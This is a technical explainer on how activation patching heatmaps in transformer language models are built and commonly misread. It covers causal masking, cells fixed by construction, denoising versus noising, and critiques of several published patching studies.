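# Common misreadings of activation patching heatmaps

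## How an activation patching heatmap is made

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network affect a given output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces an internal state with the state from the same place in a run on another prompt, and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every layer and every position in the text produces a grid of numbers, which papers usually show as a heatmap. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the parts of a trained network to work out which algorithms it runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the method.

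A bright square at layer 15 supports a narrower claim than "the model does this at layer 15", which is how people tend to read it. How much narrower depends on choices the researcher made before producing the heatmap.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets people without a research background run patching experiments. Each token occupies a position in the sequence. At each position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which every layer modifies.

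That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum: it starts as the embedding of the token (the vector the model looks up for that token), and each layer adds its output to it. For position *i* and layer *l*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what the attention part of the layer adds and *m* is what the MLP part adds. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which run side by side, and each head reads from the residual stream at some positions and writes to the residual stream at another. Heads are the only route by which information gets from one token to the next.

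Under causal masking, attention can bring information to a position only from that position and earlier ones. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, information can move from "Colosseum" to "in", but not the reverse.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only the logits at the final position matter for predicting the next word. Papers on activation patching often study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

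### Three runs and a sweep

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". If the question is how a model arrives at "Rome", the Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted prompt, an altered version that does not. The contrast is the difference between the two prompts, in this case the landmark.

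1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" again, but at one layer and one position the researcher replaces the state with the saved one from the Colosseum run. All later layers then compute as usual on what they receive.

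If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome" in the third run, the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the two landmarks to change the answer. Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark stands. The model processes those shared features in both runs, and the patch doesn't change that processing.

Researchers call the sentence about the Louvre "corrupted" even though it is well formed. This pair uses token-replacement corruption, which swaps the prompt's key tokens for comparable ones. "Corrupted" better describes Gaussian-noise corruption, where researchers damage the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens.

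Patching also requires every position in one prompt to have a counterpart in the other. If a model splits "Colosseum" into more tokens than "Louvre", the word "is" sits at a different position in each prompt, and a patch at position 5 would replace one word's state with a different word's. The documentation for `transformer_lens.patching`, a module in the widely used TransformerLens library, therefore advises using prompts with equal numbers of tokens. When that is impossible, researchers have to align the prompts another way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches the section markers in two long prompts and interpolates between the markers, so that a state from one prompt's constraint field goes into the other's constraint field. Positions in the resulting plot correspond only approximately between the two prompts.

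One patched run yields one number, which is one cell of the heatmap. To fill the rest, the researcher moves the patch to another layer or position and runs the model again. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through a case with GPT-2 small and the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Counting one token for each word and one for the comma, that is 14 positions. With 12 layers the grid has 168 cells and costs 168 patched runs, on top of the clean and corrupted ones. (The title of Nanda's essay refers to a shortcut, which uses gradients to estimate every patch at once. By his own tests it is a poor estimate for the residual stream and a good one for single heads.)

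Each of those 168 runs is a separate experiment that starts from the corrupted prompt and makes one patch, so a row of bright cells does not show the cumulative effect of several patches. Causal masking and the place where the two prompts differ determine part of a residual-stream grid in advance, so not all of the pattern is new information.

### Which state the patch overwrites

"Layer 15, last token of the landmark" refers to a location where the model has several different states. The table lists the states usually patched from a clean run into a corrupted one.

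| State | What the patch overwrites | What a large effect indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The whole running sum at one position: the token embedding and everything earlier layers added | The difference between the prompts is present at this position by this layer, in a form later layers can use |
| MLP output | Only what one MLP layer adds at that position | This layer's addition, computed on the clean prompt, can shift the answer |
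| Attention output | Only what all heads of one layer add at that position | These heads bring something to this position that can shift the answer |
| Single head | One head's part of that addition | This particular head does so |

The residual stream can be patched at different points within a layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts* patches it before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. Nanda patches at the start of each layer, so his row for layer 7 includes nothing that layer 7 contributed. A plot made by patching at the end of each layer would show the same state in the row for layer 6. A reader who compares these two kinds of plot without checking where each was patched will be off by one layer.

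TransformerLens has separate functions for patching an attention head's output, its attention pattern (how strongly it reads from each position), and its query, key and value vectors, which determine where the head reads and what it copies. Many of the resulting plots show the effect of patching a head at all positions together, with head numbers on the axis where other heatmaps have tokens.

Printed side by side, the grids look alike, with the same layers, the same tokens and the same colour bar. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, published three such plots for GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 factual statements, and the peaks differ. At the last token of the subject (the "Needle" of "Space Needle", say), restoring the residual stream raised the probability of the right answer by up to 8.7 percentage points, with the peak at layer 15. For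 MLP outputs the peak there was 6.6 points, and for attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the whole prompt. Somebody who saw only the attention plot would look for the action at the end of the sentence, and somebody who saw only the MLP plot would look at the subject. Both plots can be right, because they answer different questions. (The heights do not compare directly either, since Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent MLP layers at once.)

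### Denoising and noising

Patching a clean state into a corrupted run, as in the Colosseum example, is called denoising. It tests whether the patched state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A researcher can also patch a state from the corrupted Louvre run into the clean Colosseum run, which is called noising. This tests whether the replaced state was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The names are a little misleading because neither method has to involve noise.

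Within the same model, a component can score high under denoising and zero under noising, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which component C takes its input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, denoising only A or only B does nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one input, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, while noising A alone does nothing because B still provides the input C needs.

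Whether a state is sufficient also depends on the run that receives the patch. A state from the Colosseum run may be enough to produce "Rome" after "The Louvre is in", where the next word should already be a place, but it may not be enough in a sentence that doesn't lead to a place. Nanda considers sufficiency, even in this limited sense, much stronger evidence than showing that a state matters, though he thinks both are worth having.

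### From output to colour

Each heatmap cell shows a single number, but a model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers usually reduce these scores to the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. For the landmarks, this is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". It is positive when "Rome" has the higher logit and negative when "Paris" does. A component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because the sentence calls for a city, does not affect the difference. The logit difference also gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. At +4, "Rome" is about 55 times as likely as "Paris", and at −4 the ratio is reversed.

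Raw logit differences vary from one pair of prompts to the next, so researchers rescale them. The restoration score divides the change caused by the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented but typical denoising example, the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch raises the logit difference by 2 − (−4) = 6, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4 − (−4) = 8, so the cell gets 6/8 = 0.75. Before the patch, "Paris" was about 55 times as likely as "Rome", and afterwards "Rome" is about 7 times as likely as "Paris".

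On this scale, 0 is the corrupted result and 1 is the clean one. A noising patch that has no effect scores 1, and one that breaks the behaviour entirely scores 0, so low scores in a noising plot mark the patches with large effects. The score typically lies between 0 and 1 (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*), but the formula allows values outside that range. For example, a patch that pushes the model further towards "Paris" scores below 0. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) points out that when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, dividing by that difference can turn a modest change in the logits into a large score.

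Some heatmaps use a different scale. Meng and colleagues plotted changes in the probability of the right answer, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) measures the change in the logit of the target token alone. Because the units differ, the colours of two such plots can't be compared directly.

### Two tasks and a short history

The method came into language-model research from causal mediation analysis, which is used in fields such as medicine to separate direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly and also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a model's internal components as the intermediate step, the role aspirin has in the drug example. In their example, a GPT-2 model continued "The nurse said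 that" with "she" at 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%. They then kept the nurse sentence, set a single neuron to the value it would have had with "man", and measured how much of the shift came through that neuron. They did the same for attention heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and drew the results for GPT-2 small as a heatmap of heads by layers. A few heads in the middle layers stood out, and intervening on 10 of them matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

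Meng and colleagues introduced the grid of layers by token positions. They also introduced factual recall, the first of two tasks that recur in debates over these plots, in which the model completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the right word, "Seattle". Their version of denoising, called causal tracing, corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restores one clean state at a time and records how far the probability of the right answer recovers. (Others use "causal tracing" more loosely, sometimes for denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name.) Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the peaks at the last subject token, that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

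The second task is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The task can be solved by choosing the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes a convenient corrupted prompt, because the sentence stays natural and the correct answer changes to "John".

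Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including the name mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They found the heads mostly by path patching, a refinement that patches one component's effect on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. They patched in the noising direction, using states from sentences with three unrelated names. IOI is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary along controlled dimensions, and the results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

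Patching grids are now common. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) computes a restoration score for every layer and token position in models that count the letters in a word, then does the same for single heads and MLP layers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the formula given above to a non-language task, in which small transformers predict the rank of an elliptic curve. The clean and corrupted inputs are curves of rank 0 and rank 1. Lincroft and colleagues built a tool in which users patch a model by dragging one cell of a grid onto another.

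Activation patching is a familiar technique, but it has no standard procedure. Zhang and Nanda found that papers tended to differ in how they corrupted prompts and measured outputs, and that changing these methods could change which components appear important.

### What one cell supports

Suppose the 0.75 computed above sits in a residual-stream heatmap, in the row for layer 15 and the column for the landmark's last token, and that each layer's patch goes in at its start. Written out in full, the cell supports this:

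As the model runs on "The Louvre is in", we replace the residual stream entering layer 15 at the last token of "Louvre" with its value at the matching token of "The Colosseum is in". This raises the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" from −4 to +2. The increase of 6 is 0.75 of the gap between the two unpatched runs.

Each part of this clumsy sentence restricts the claim. It specifies the patched state, which is the running sum entering layer 15 and not what layer 15 itself computes, and the contrast between the Colosseum and the Louvre. It also specifies that the patch goes from the clean run into the corrupted one, so the result shows what is enough to restore "Rome" but not what "Rome" depends on. It names the prompts and the output measure, which is a difference between two logits on a scale set by two particular runs. For a heatmap averaged over 1,000 pairs, the claim would be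 about the mean of 1,000 such numbers, which may not describe any one of them.

The claim "Layer 15 is where the model stores the location of the Colosseum" preserves very little of the result besides the layer number. Most misreadings omit only one of the five qualifiers: the state, the contrast, the direction, the measure or the prompts.

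## What the layout of a residual-stream grid shows by construction

A reader can predict many of the hundreds of cells in a residual-stream heatmap before running the model. Their values follow from causal masking, where the two prompts differ, and the fact that the model makes its prediction only at the last position. An untrained network with random weights would produce the same values in these cells, as long as its outputs on the two prompts differed. Readers who don't discount these cells will mistake their values for evidence of what the model has learned.

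### Values known before the experiment

Call the embeddings level 0 and the residual stream after layer *l* level *l*, up to level *L* after the last layer. Everything the model computes from level *l* onwards depends only on the states at that level. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the final logit difference is therefore some function of those *n* states:

$$LD = F_l\left(h_1^{(l)}, h_2^{(l)}, \dots, h_n^{(l)}\right)$$

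Write *h* for the clean states and *h̃* for the corrupted ones. A denoising patch at position *i* gives the function the corrupted states with one clean state among them:

$$LD_{\text{patched}} = F_l\left(\tilde h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}, \dots, \tilde h_n^{(l)}\right)$$

If the clean and corrupted states at position *i* are equal, the patch replaces a vector with itself and the restoration score is 0. If position *i* is the only place where the two lists differ, the patched list is the clean list, and the score is 1. Four results follow for any causal transformer and any task, up to rounding error:

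- Positions before the first differing token score 0 at every level. Causal masking keeps them from receiving anything from the changed token, so their states are the same in both runs.
- If only one token differs, patching its embedding scores 1, since the model then runs on the clean prompt. Every other embedding scores 0.
- After the last layer, the final position scores 1 and all others score 0, because only the final position's state goes into the prediction.
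- Patching all positions together scores 1 at every level.

For "The Colosseum is in" against "The Louvre is in", and supposing that each landmark is a single token, this is what the researcher knows without an experiment:

| Patched state | The | Landmark | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After any layer in between | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| After the last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

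The landmark's column must start at 1 and end at 0, while the column for "in" must start at 0 and end at 1. Whenever an earlier token decides the answer, the plot must therefore have a region of high scores at the changed token in the early layers and another at the final token in the late layers. The early and late sites that Meng and colleagues reported for factual recall have this layout. Finding both regions shows only that the landmark affects the answer, which the two unpatched runs had already shown.

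Only the cells with question marks can hold surprising results. Scores in the landmark's column may fall at layer 3 or at layer 30, suddenly or gradually. The information may be held at "is" for some layers before it reaches the last token, which would raise the scores in part of a column that starts and ends at 0. The landmark and the last token may both score high in the same layer, if the last token already has what it needs while later layers still read the landmark. There may also be a gap where neither scores high. This can happen when several heads carry parts of the information in different layers. Halfway through, patching the landmark is too late to change the corrupted parts that the last token has already received, and patching the last token doesn't stop it from receiving more corrupted parts from the landmark.

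When the changed token is the last token, its column scores 1 at every level because no other position differs. The scale is reversed for noising, so the 0s and 1s that this argument gives for denoising are swapped.

### When more than one token differs

Many contrasts change several tokens, which leaves fewer cells with values known in advance. Positions before the first difference still score 0, as do the embeddings of all unchanged tokens. The row after the last layer is the same as for a single-token change. Patching a single embedding no longer has to score 1, but patching all the changed embeddings together does.

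Patching the embedding of one of three changed words at level 0 has the same effect as running the model on a prompt with that word from the clean prompt and the other two from the corrupted one. The score therefore depends on how the model handles this mixed prompt. The model may give the clean answer, the corrupted answer or something else, and a negative score is quite possible.

The same applies to Gaussian-noise corruption when the subject has several tokens. If a researcher adds noise to "Space" and "Needle", restoring only the embedding of "Needle" leaves "Space" noisy, so the setup does not determine the score. Restoring both embeddings reproduces the clean run. If the subject has only one token, restoring its embedding gives a score of 1, as with token replacement. The setup therefore constrains early-layer scores less in causal tracing than in a one-word swap, but it constrains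 late-layer scores just as much.

### A lookup that changes no cell

A toy model with four layers could complete the two landmark sentences as follows. The MLP in layer 1 turns the landmark into its city, so after layer 1 the state at "Colosseum" contains "Rome". A head in layer 2 copies the city from the landmark to the last token. Layers 3 and 4 do nothing for this task.

Patching the embedding at the landmark scores 1. Patching the landmark after layer 1 also scores 1, since the head in layer 2 then reads "Rome" from that position. Patching it after layer 2 has no effect, because the head has already copied "Paris" to the end and no later layer reads the landmark.

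At the last token, the embedding and the state after layer 1 are the same in both runs, so patching them scores 0. From layer 2 through the final layer, the state at that position contains the city.

| Patched state | Landmark | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

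This model's most interesting step is in layer 1, which retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. The landmark's column is 1 both before and after that layer, because patching the whole stream transfers "Colosseum" just as well as "Rome". The grid shows only the copying in layer 2.

If the head in layer 2 instead copies the landmark's identity to the last token, and the MLP in layer 3 looks up the city at the last token, the grid stays exactly the same. Someone who took the bright landmark column to mean that the model finds the city at the landmark would therefore be right about the original model but wrong about this one.

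Patching MLP outputs distinguishes the two models. In the original model, patching in the clean output of layer 1's MLP at the landmark is enough to produce "Rome". In the altered model, that patch has no effect, but patching in the clean output of layer 3's MLP at the last token is enough. By contrast, the residual grid itself would show if the city passed through an intermediate token. If the head in layer 2 copied the city to "is", and a head in layer 3 copied it from there to "in", the column for "is" would read 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

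In the toy model, the last token scores 1 in the rows for layers 2, 3 and 4 because one head wrote the city once and the residual stream, being a running sum, kept it. The three scores don't show that all three layers work on the answer. A stripe that runs through twenty layers of a real model may also come from one write at the start and one read at the end. A whole-stream patch gives nearly the same score whether the layers in between compute something relevant or nothing, so the places to look are the ends of the stripe.

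### The IOI grid in GPT-2 small

Nanda builds his grid from the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", whose answer is "Mary". He changes the second "John" to "Mary" to get the corrupted prompt, whose answer is "John". He patches at the start of each layer, so the first row shows the effect of patching the embeddings.

The changed token is the tenth. The nine positions before it score 0 in all 12 rows, which accounts for 108 of the 168 cells. In the first row the second "John" scores 1 and the four tokens after it score 0, which accounts for five more. That leaves 55 cells, under a third of the plot, for the experiment to fill in. (The last row is not among the known ones here, because a patch at the start of the last layer still has that layer ahead of it.)

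In those 55 cells, the high scores stay at the second "John" through the early layers, then shift to the final "to" around layers 7 and 8 and remain there. The shift itself was certain beforehand, but its depth is a result, and it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by other means. In their account, heads in those layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, the repeated name), pass information about which name occurs twice to the last token. This keeps the later name mover heads from copying that name.

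The grid alone would not have established that account. Nanda points out that he is tracking information about which name is the second subject, not how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues found heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. But the model could instead copy the bare name "John" to the end in layers 7 and 8, and later heads could copy any name except the one already there, with no check for duplicates at the second "John". Both versions produce the same plot, for the same reason that the toy lookup changed no cell.

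The column for the first "Mary", the fourth token, is also easy to misread. It scores 0 in every row, even though the position is very important to the output because the name mover heads take the answer from it. The score is 0 because both prompts have "Mary" there, and a patch can only transfer what differs between them.

A different contrast gives a different grid for the same task and model. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched GPT-2 small using 30 pairs of IOI sentences that differ only in the names. The paper describes high scores at the indirect object's name throughout the network, large negative scores at the subject's name in the early layers that fade by the middle layers, and high scores at the last token by layers 10 and 11. It calls the negative scores "the signature of S-inhibition".

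The contrast between the two prompts shows that this reading is wrong. Suppose the clean sentence has Mary and John, with John repeated, and the corrupted one has Alice and Bob, with Bob repeated. Only three tokens differ, so patching in the first row amounts to running the model on ordinary sentences that mix the two prompts. Patching the embedding of the first "John", for example, gives "When Alice and John went to the store, Bob gave a bag to". The score increases with the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Mary does not occur in this sentence and John is a plausible recipient, so the logit of "John" should rise and the score should fall below 0.

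None of this requires S-inhibition, which suppresses a name that occurs twice. John occurs only once in the mixed sentence. If S-inhibition did act on "John" here, it would lower that name's logit and raise the score. The fading in later layers is also weak evidence, because every column except the last has to reach 0 by the end.

The mixed sentences change with other names, but the same check applies. It consists of writing them out, running the model on them without patching, and seeing whether they produce the early scores. To look for S-inhibition, one could patch both occurrences of "John" together, which makes "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a bag to", and compare the result with patching either one alone.

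The late part of the plot is more useful. In Munigety's grid the last token becomes active by layers 10 and 11, and in Nanda's the shift comes around layers 7 and 8. This gap comes from how the prompts in each pair differ, not from the patching convention, since both patch at the start of a layer. Nanda's two prompts have the same names in the opening clause, so only the information about which name to avoid has to reach the last token. In Munigety's grid the name itself has to reach it, and the name mover heads that Munigety recovers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, move it there. Patching one of them alone, head 9 of layer 9, scored 1.02. The layer in which information reaches the last token in IOI therefore depends on which information is meant.

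### Measuring a transfer

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured a transfer closely enough to show which parts of such a plot can turn out differently than expected. Their model, Laya, has 28 layers and answers multiple-choice questions about a text in one pass. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description. A marker token in front of the option produces its score. The model is supposed to go by the descriptions, and Khan and Shaik tested this by moving each name onto another option's description. The version they examined most closely then picked the option with the right name and the wrong description in 67% of 320 questions.

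They then copied states from the run with the original names into the run with the moved names, one kind of token at a time, and measured how far the correct option's lead over its best rival recovered. These are the scores on the two sets of questions they used to select components:

| Patched after layer | Name tokens | Marker tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
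| 16 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 17 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 24 | about 0 | 1.00 |

The names differ between the two runs and the markers produce the output, so high scores had to move from the names to the markers at some point, but the setup did not determine at which layers. Before running the experiments, the researchers predicted in writing that information from the names would reach the markers in the first third of the network, and this was wrong. Most of the shift happens between layers 12 and 16, with jumps at 13 and 16. On two further sets of questions, the shift at layer 16 was less abrupt, with the names still scoring 0.66 and the markers 0.70.

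Khan and colleagues confirmed the location in a separate experiment by blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. The share of answers that followed the name fell from 67% to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. When they blocked one layer at a time, the effect was by far the largest at layer 16, where the score in the name column drops. Blocking windows of layers that ended before layer 14 had much less effect. The names keep a score of about 0.9 from layer 8 to layer 15, even though the markers do not need to attend to them in most of those layers.

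Laya is a bidirectional encoder, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Unlike in GPT-2, tokens before the first changed name therefore need not score 0. Khan and colleagues found that the tokens of the question, the text and the descriptions never scored more than 0.05 in either direction, which is evidence that information about the names reaches the markers without passing through those tokens. In a causal model, low scores for tokens before the names would not be evidence of this, because those scores have to be 0. Laya also has two further transformer layers after the encoder that mix all positions again, so even the score of 1.00 at the markers after layer 24 is a measured result and not guaranteed by construction.

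A transfer can also come in two parts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Both the month and the number of months to add must reach the last token. The number arrives at layer 15, and the MLP of layer 18 combines it with the month. The model computes the ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, before converting 14 to February.

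With prompts that differ only in the number, a whole-stream grid could have found the number's arrival at layer 15, but it would probably have missed the addition. Once the last token holds the month and the number, copying its entire state gives the same answer whether that state contains the two ingredients or the finished sum. Feucht and colleagues detected the addition because they patched only a small subspace of the stream (8 dimensions for months), which they had trained to carry one quantity and leave the rest alone. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the part for the month changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, the figure was about 80 percentage points lower, because the MLP had already used the month in the addition. A narrower patch like this can find a lookup or calculation that happens at one position and that the full grid misses.

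### When a score of 1 carries no information

Patching clean activations into every position at one layer always gives a recovery score of 1, whatever the model. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied activation patching to TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Replacing the full residual stream after any single layer with its clean values recovered the prediction by about 100%. The paper describes this as consistent with a "highly distributed representation" that preserves enough information for the prediction throughout the network.

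The flat line at 100% is consistent with any account of where the model does its work. The later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run, so they compute the same thing. A model that did all its work in its third layer would give the same line. The other experiments in the paper do not depend on this result. The scores from patching single attention heads were not fixed by construction, and they varied. On one of the two datasets, one head recovered 13.2% of the gap at layer 5, and two others in later layers scored −25.5% and −18.5%.

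*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) treats the same kind of result as a sanity check on the code. Part of the paper patches Mamba-130M, a language model with 24 blocks in place of transformer layers. Mamba has no attention heads and passes information along the text through a state that it updates token by token. Jiang trained it on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Patching after the last block, at the position where the model gives its answer, recovered 1.000 on both tasks with no variation. Jiang notes that this is trivial because only the output step follows.

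One block earlier, the score was 0.975 for the bits and 0.984 for the brackets. At that point the last block can still bring in corrupted information from earlier in the text, but it evidently brings in little that affects the answer. The two rows look the same on a colour scale, but a reader can learn about the model only from the earlier one, because the score of 1.000 shows only that the hook works.

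For the same reason, "the layer with the greatest effect" is a poor summary of a residual-stream grid. In a one-token contrast, the changed token's embedding and the last token's final state both score 1 by construction. If a cell in between happens to score 1.02, its layer becomes the one with the greatest effect.

### Positions and layers that do not line up

The known values also help to find mistakes, since a plot that violates them must contain one. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each of 300 questions and patched states from the correct run into the incorrect one, layer by layer. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average score was close to 0 at all depths. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was around 1 or higher at all depths, including the first layers, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions.

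Marín traced the StableLM-2 result to the code. That model's software stores its layers in a different container, so the numbering of the saved states did not match the numbering of the layers that received them. The code inserted states from near the end of the network at every layer, which explains the even row of high scores. The paper excludes the model from its conclusions.

The paper's decision to reject the plot is sounder than its argument for doing so. It argues that a valid patch at the input to the first layer cannot restore the answer, but in the landmark example a valid patch there does so every time. If the two runs differ only in the appended token, as the paper's method section describes, a patch at that token must score exactly 1 at every layer of every model. By that standard, StableLM-2's 1.38 is wrong, but so is LLaMA-2's 0, which the paper treats as a clean negative result.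 Some of the sample answers in the paper's appendix are whole sentences. If the experiment used those, many tokens differ and the expected values change. Patching all positions at once would show which models the code handles properly, because the score must be 1 for every model, provided the two runs have the same length.

Jiang describes two smaller slips of this kind, which are harder to notice and come from the way common software returns hidden states. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the returned stream does not yet include that output, so a researcher who saves it gets the state from one block earlier. The difference, relative to the size of the true state, was 0.31 in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 at both ends. In the GPT-NeoX architecture, which the Pythia models use, the last entry in the list of saved states has already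 gone through the final normalization, so copying it back into the output of the last layer inserts a vector of the wrong scale. Jiang avoids these problems by capturing and replacing states at the same point in the code, as does Marín's corrected version.

Misaligned positions are common because natural sentence pairs rarely have matching words in matching places. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares prompts such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" with neutral ones such as "I just received an email about my PhD program today". When the prompts in a pair differ in length, the method pads the shorter one on the left. This lines up the ends of the prompts but not the words that matter. For example, "My contract was renewed with a significant pay increase" is two words longer than its neutral partner, "My contract renewal came through this week". If each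 word is one token, the state of "renewed" is patched into the position of "contract", and the shared opening, "My contract", is offset by two places.

Equal length does not guarantee that positions match either. The two sentences about the PhD have ten words each, but the fourth word is "rejected" in one and "an" in the other, and "my" is the sixth word in one and the seventh in the other. The cell at the fourth position measures the effect of replacing the state of "an" with that of "rejected". This is a legitimate experiment, but a column label showing only one of the two words would hide the mismatch. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by patching only names with the same number of tokens in both runs, about 86% of them. This is presumably why the scores for their name tokens never quite reach 1 in the early layers, as they would with a complete patch.

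Venkatesh reports that in three models from the Llama and Qwen families, bad news has its greatest effect at 14 to 27% of the network's depth and good news at 53 to 66%. Venkatesh concludes that models process negative outcomes early and positive ones later. How to interpret these percentages depends on how many positions each patch covered, which the paper doesn't make clear. It describes replacing the residual stream "at layer *l*" without specifying a position, but the heatmaps in the appendix show the results of patching one position at a time.

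If each patch covered all positions, its effect should be the same at every layer, and the choice of a peak layer would be arbitrary. The clear difference between good and bad news suggests that the patches did not cover all positions. If the figures come from single cells, the reported peak may be either the early patch at the changed words or the late patch at the final token, since the layout leads us to expect large effects at both. Bad news could then peak early merely because patching the word "rejected" into the neutral sentence moves the output slightly more than patching the final token's state does. Plotting the outcome word's column and the last token's column separately, for pairs that differ only in that word, would show whether bad news really reaches the end of the prompt in earlier layers than good news.

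## Why a peak does not mark where something is stored

Suppose a heatmap passes every check so far. The positions line up, the cells with known values have those values, and the landmark's column peaks at layer 15. Papers often go on to say that the fact is "at layer 15", which can mean three different things:

- The state there carries the information. After layer 15, the residual stream at "Colosseum" contains something that later layers can turn into "Rome".
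- A component there computes it. An MLP or a head in layer 15 receives input that identifies the Colosseum and adds "Rome", which the stream did not contain before.
- The weights there store it. When the model learned that the Colosseum is in Rome, the change that mattered was a change to the parameters of layer 15.

The three claims can be true of different layers. If the MLP in layer 4 looks up the city and a head in layer 20 copies it to the last token, a patch at layer 15 restores the answer even though layer 15, like the idle layers of the toy lookup model, does nothing for this fact. People probably treat the claims as interchangeable because all three are sometimes true of the same layer.

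Now suppose layer 15 has an MLP that amplifies the representation of any city already in the residual stream. Patching this MLP's output alone may be enough to restore "Rome", even though its weights contain nothing about the Colosseum. Without this MLP, the model would still answer "Rome", but with less confidence.

A high score in a residual-stream heatmap is direct evidence only that the patched state carries the information. A heatmap of MLP outputs comes closer to showing computation, because each patch leaves out what earlier layers wrote to the stream, but the city-boosting MLP would also score high there. Neither kind of patch changes the model's weights, so a claim about storage always needs further evidence.

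### What a patched state inherits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in layer 1 responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

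The neuron needs both of its inputs, just as component C needs both A and B in the first version of the toy circuit. So denoising just one of them, the head's output or the embedding of "Peace", does nothing, and only denoising the neuron's output restores "Prize". Noising has an effect at the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

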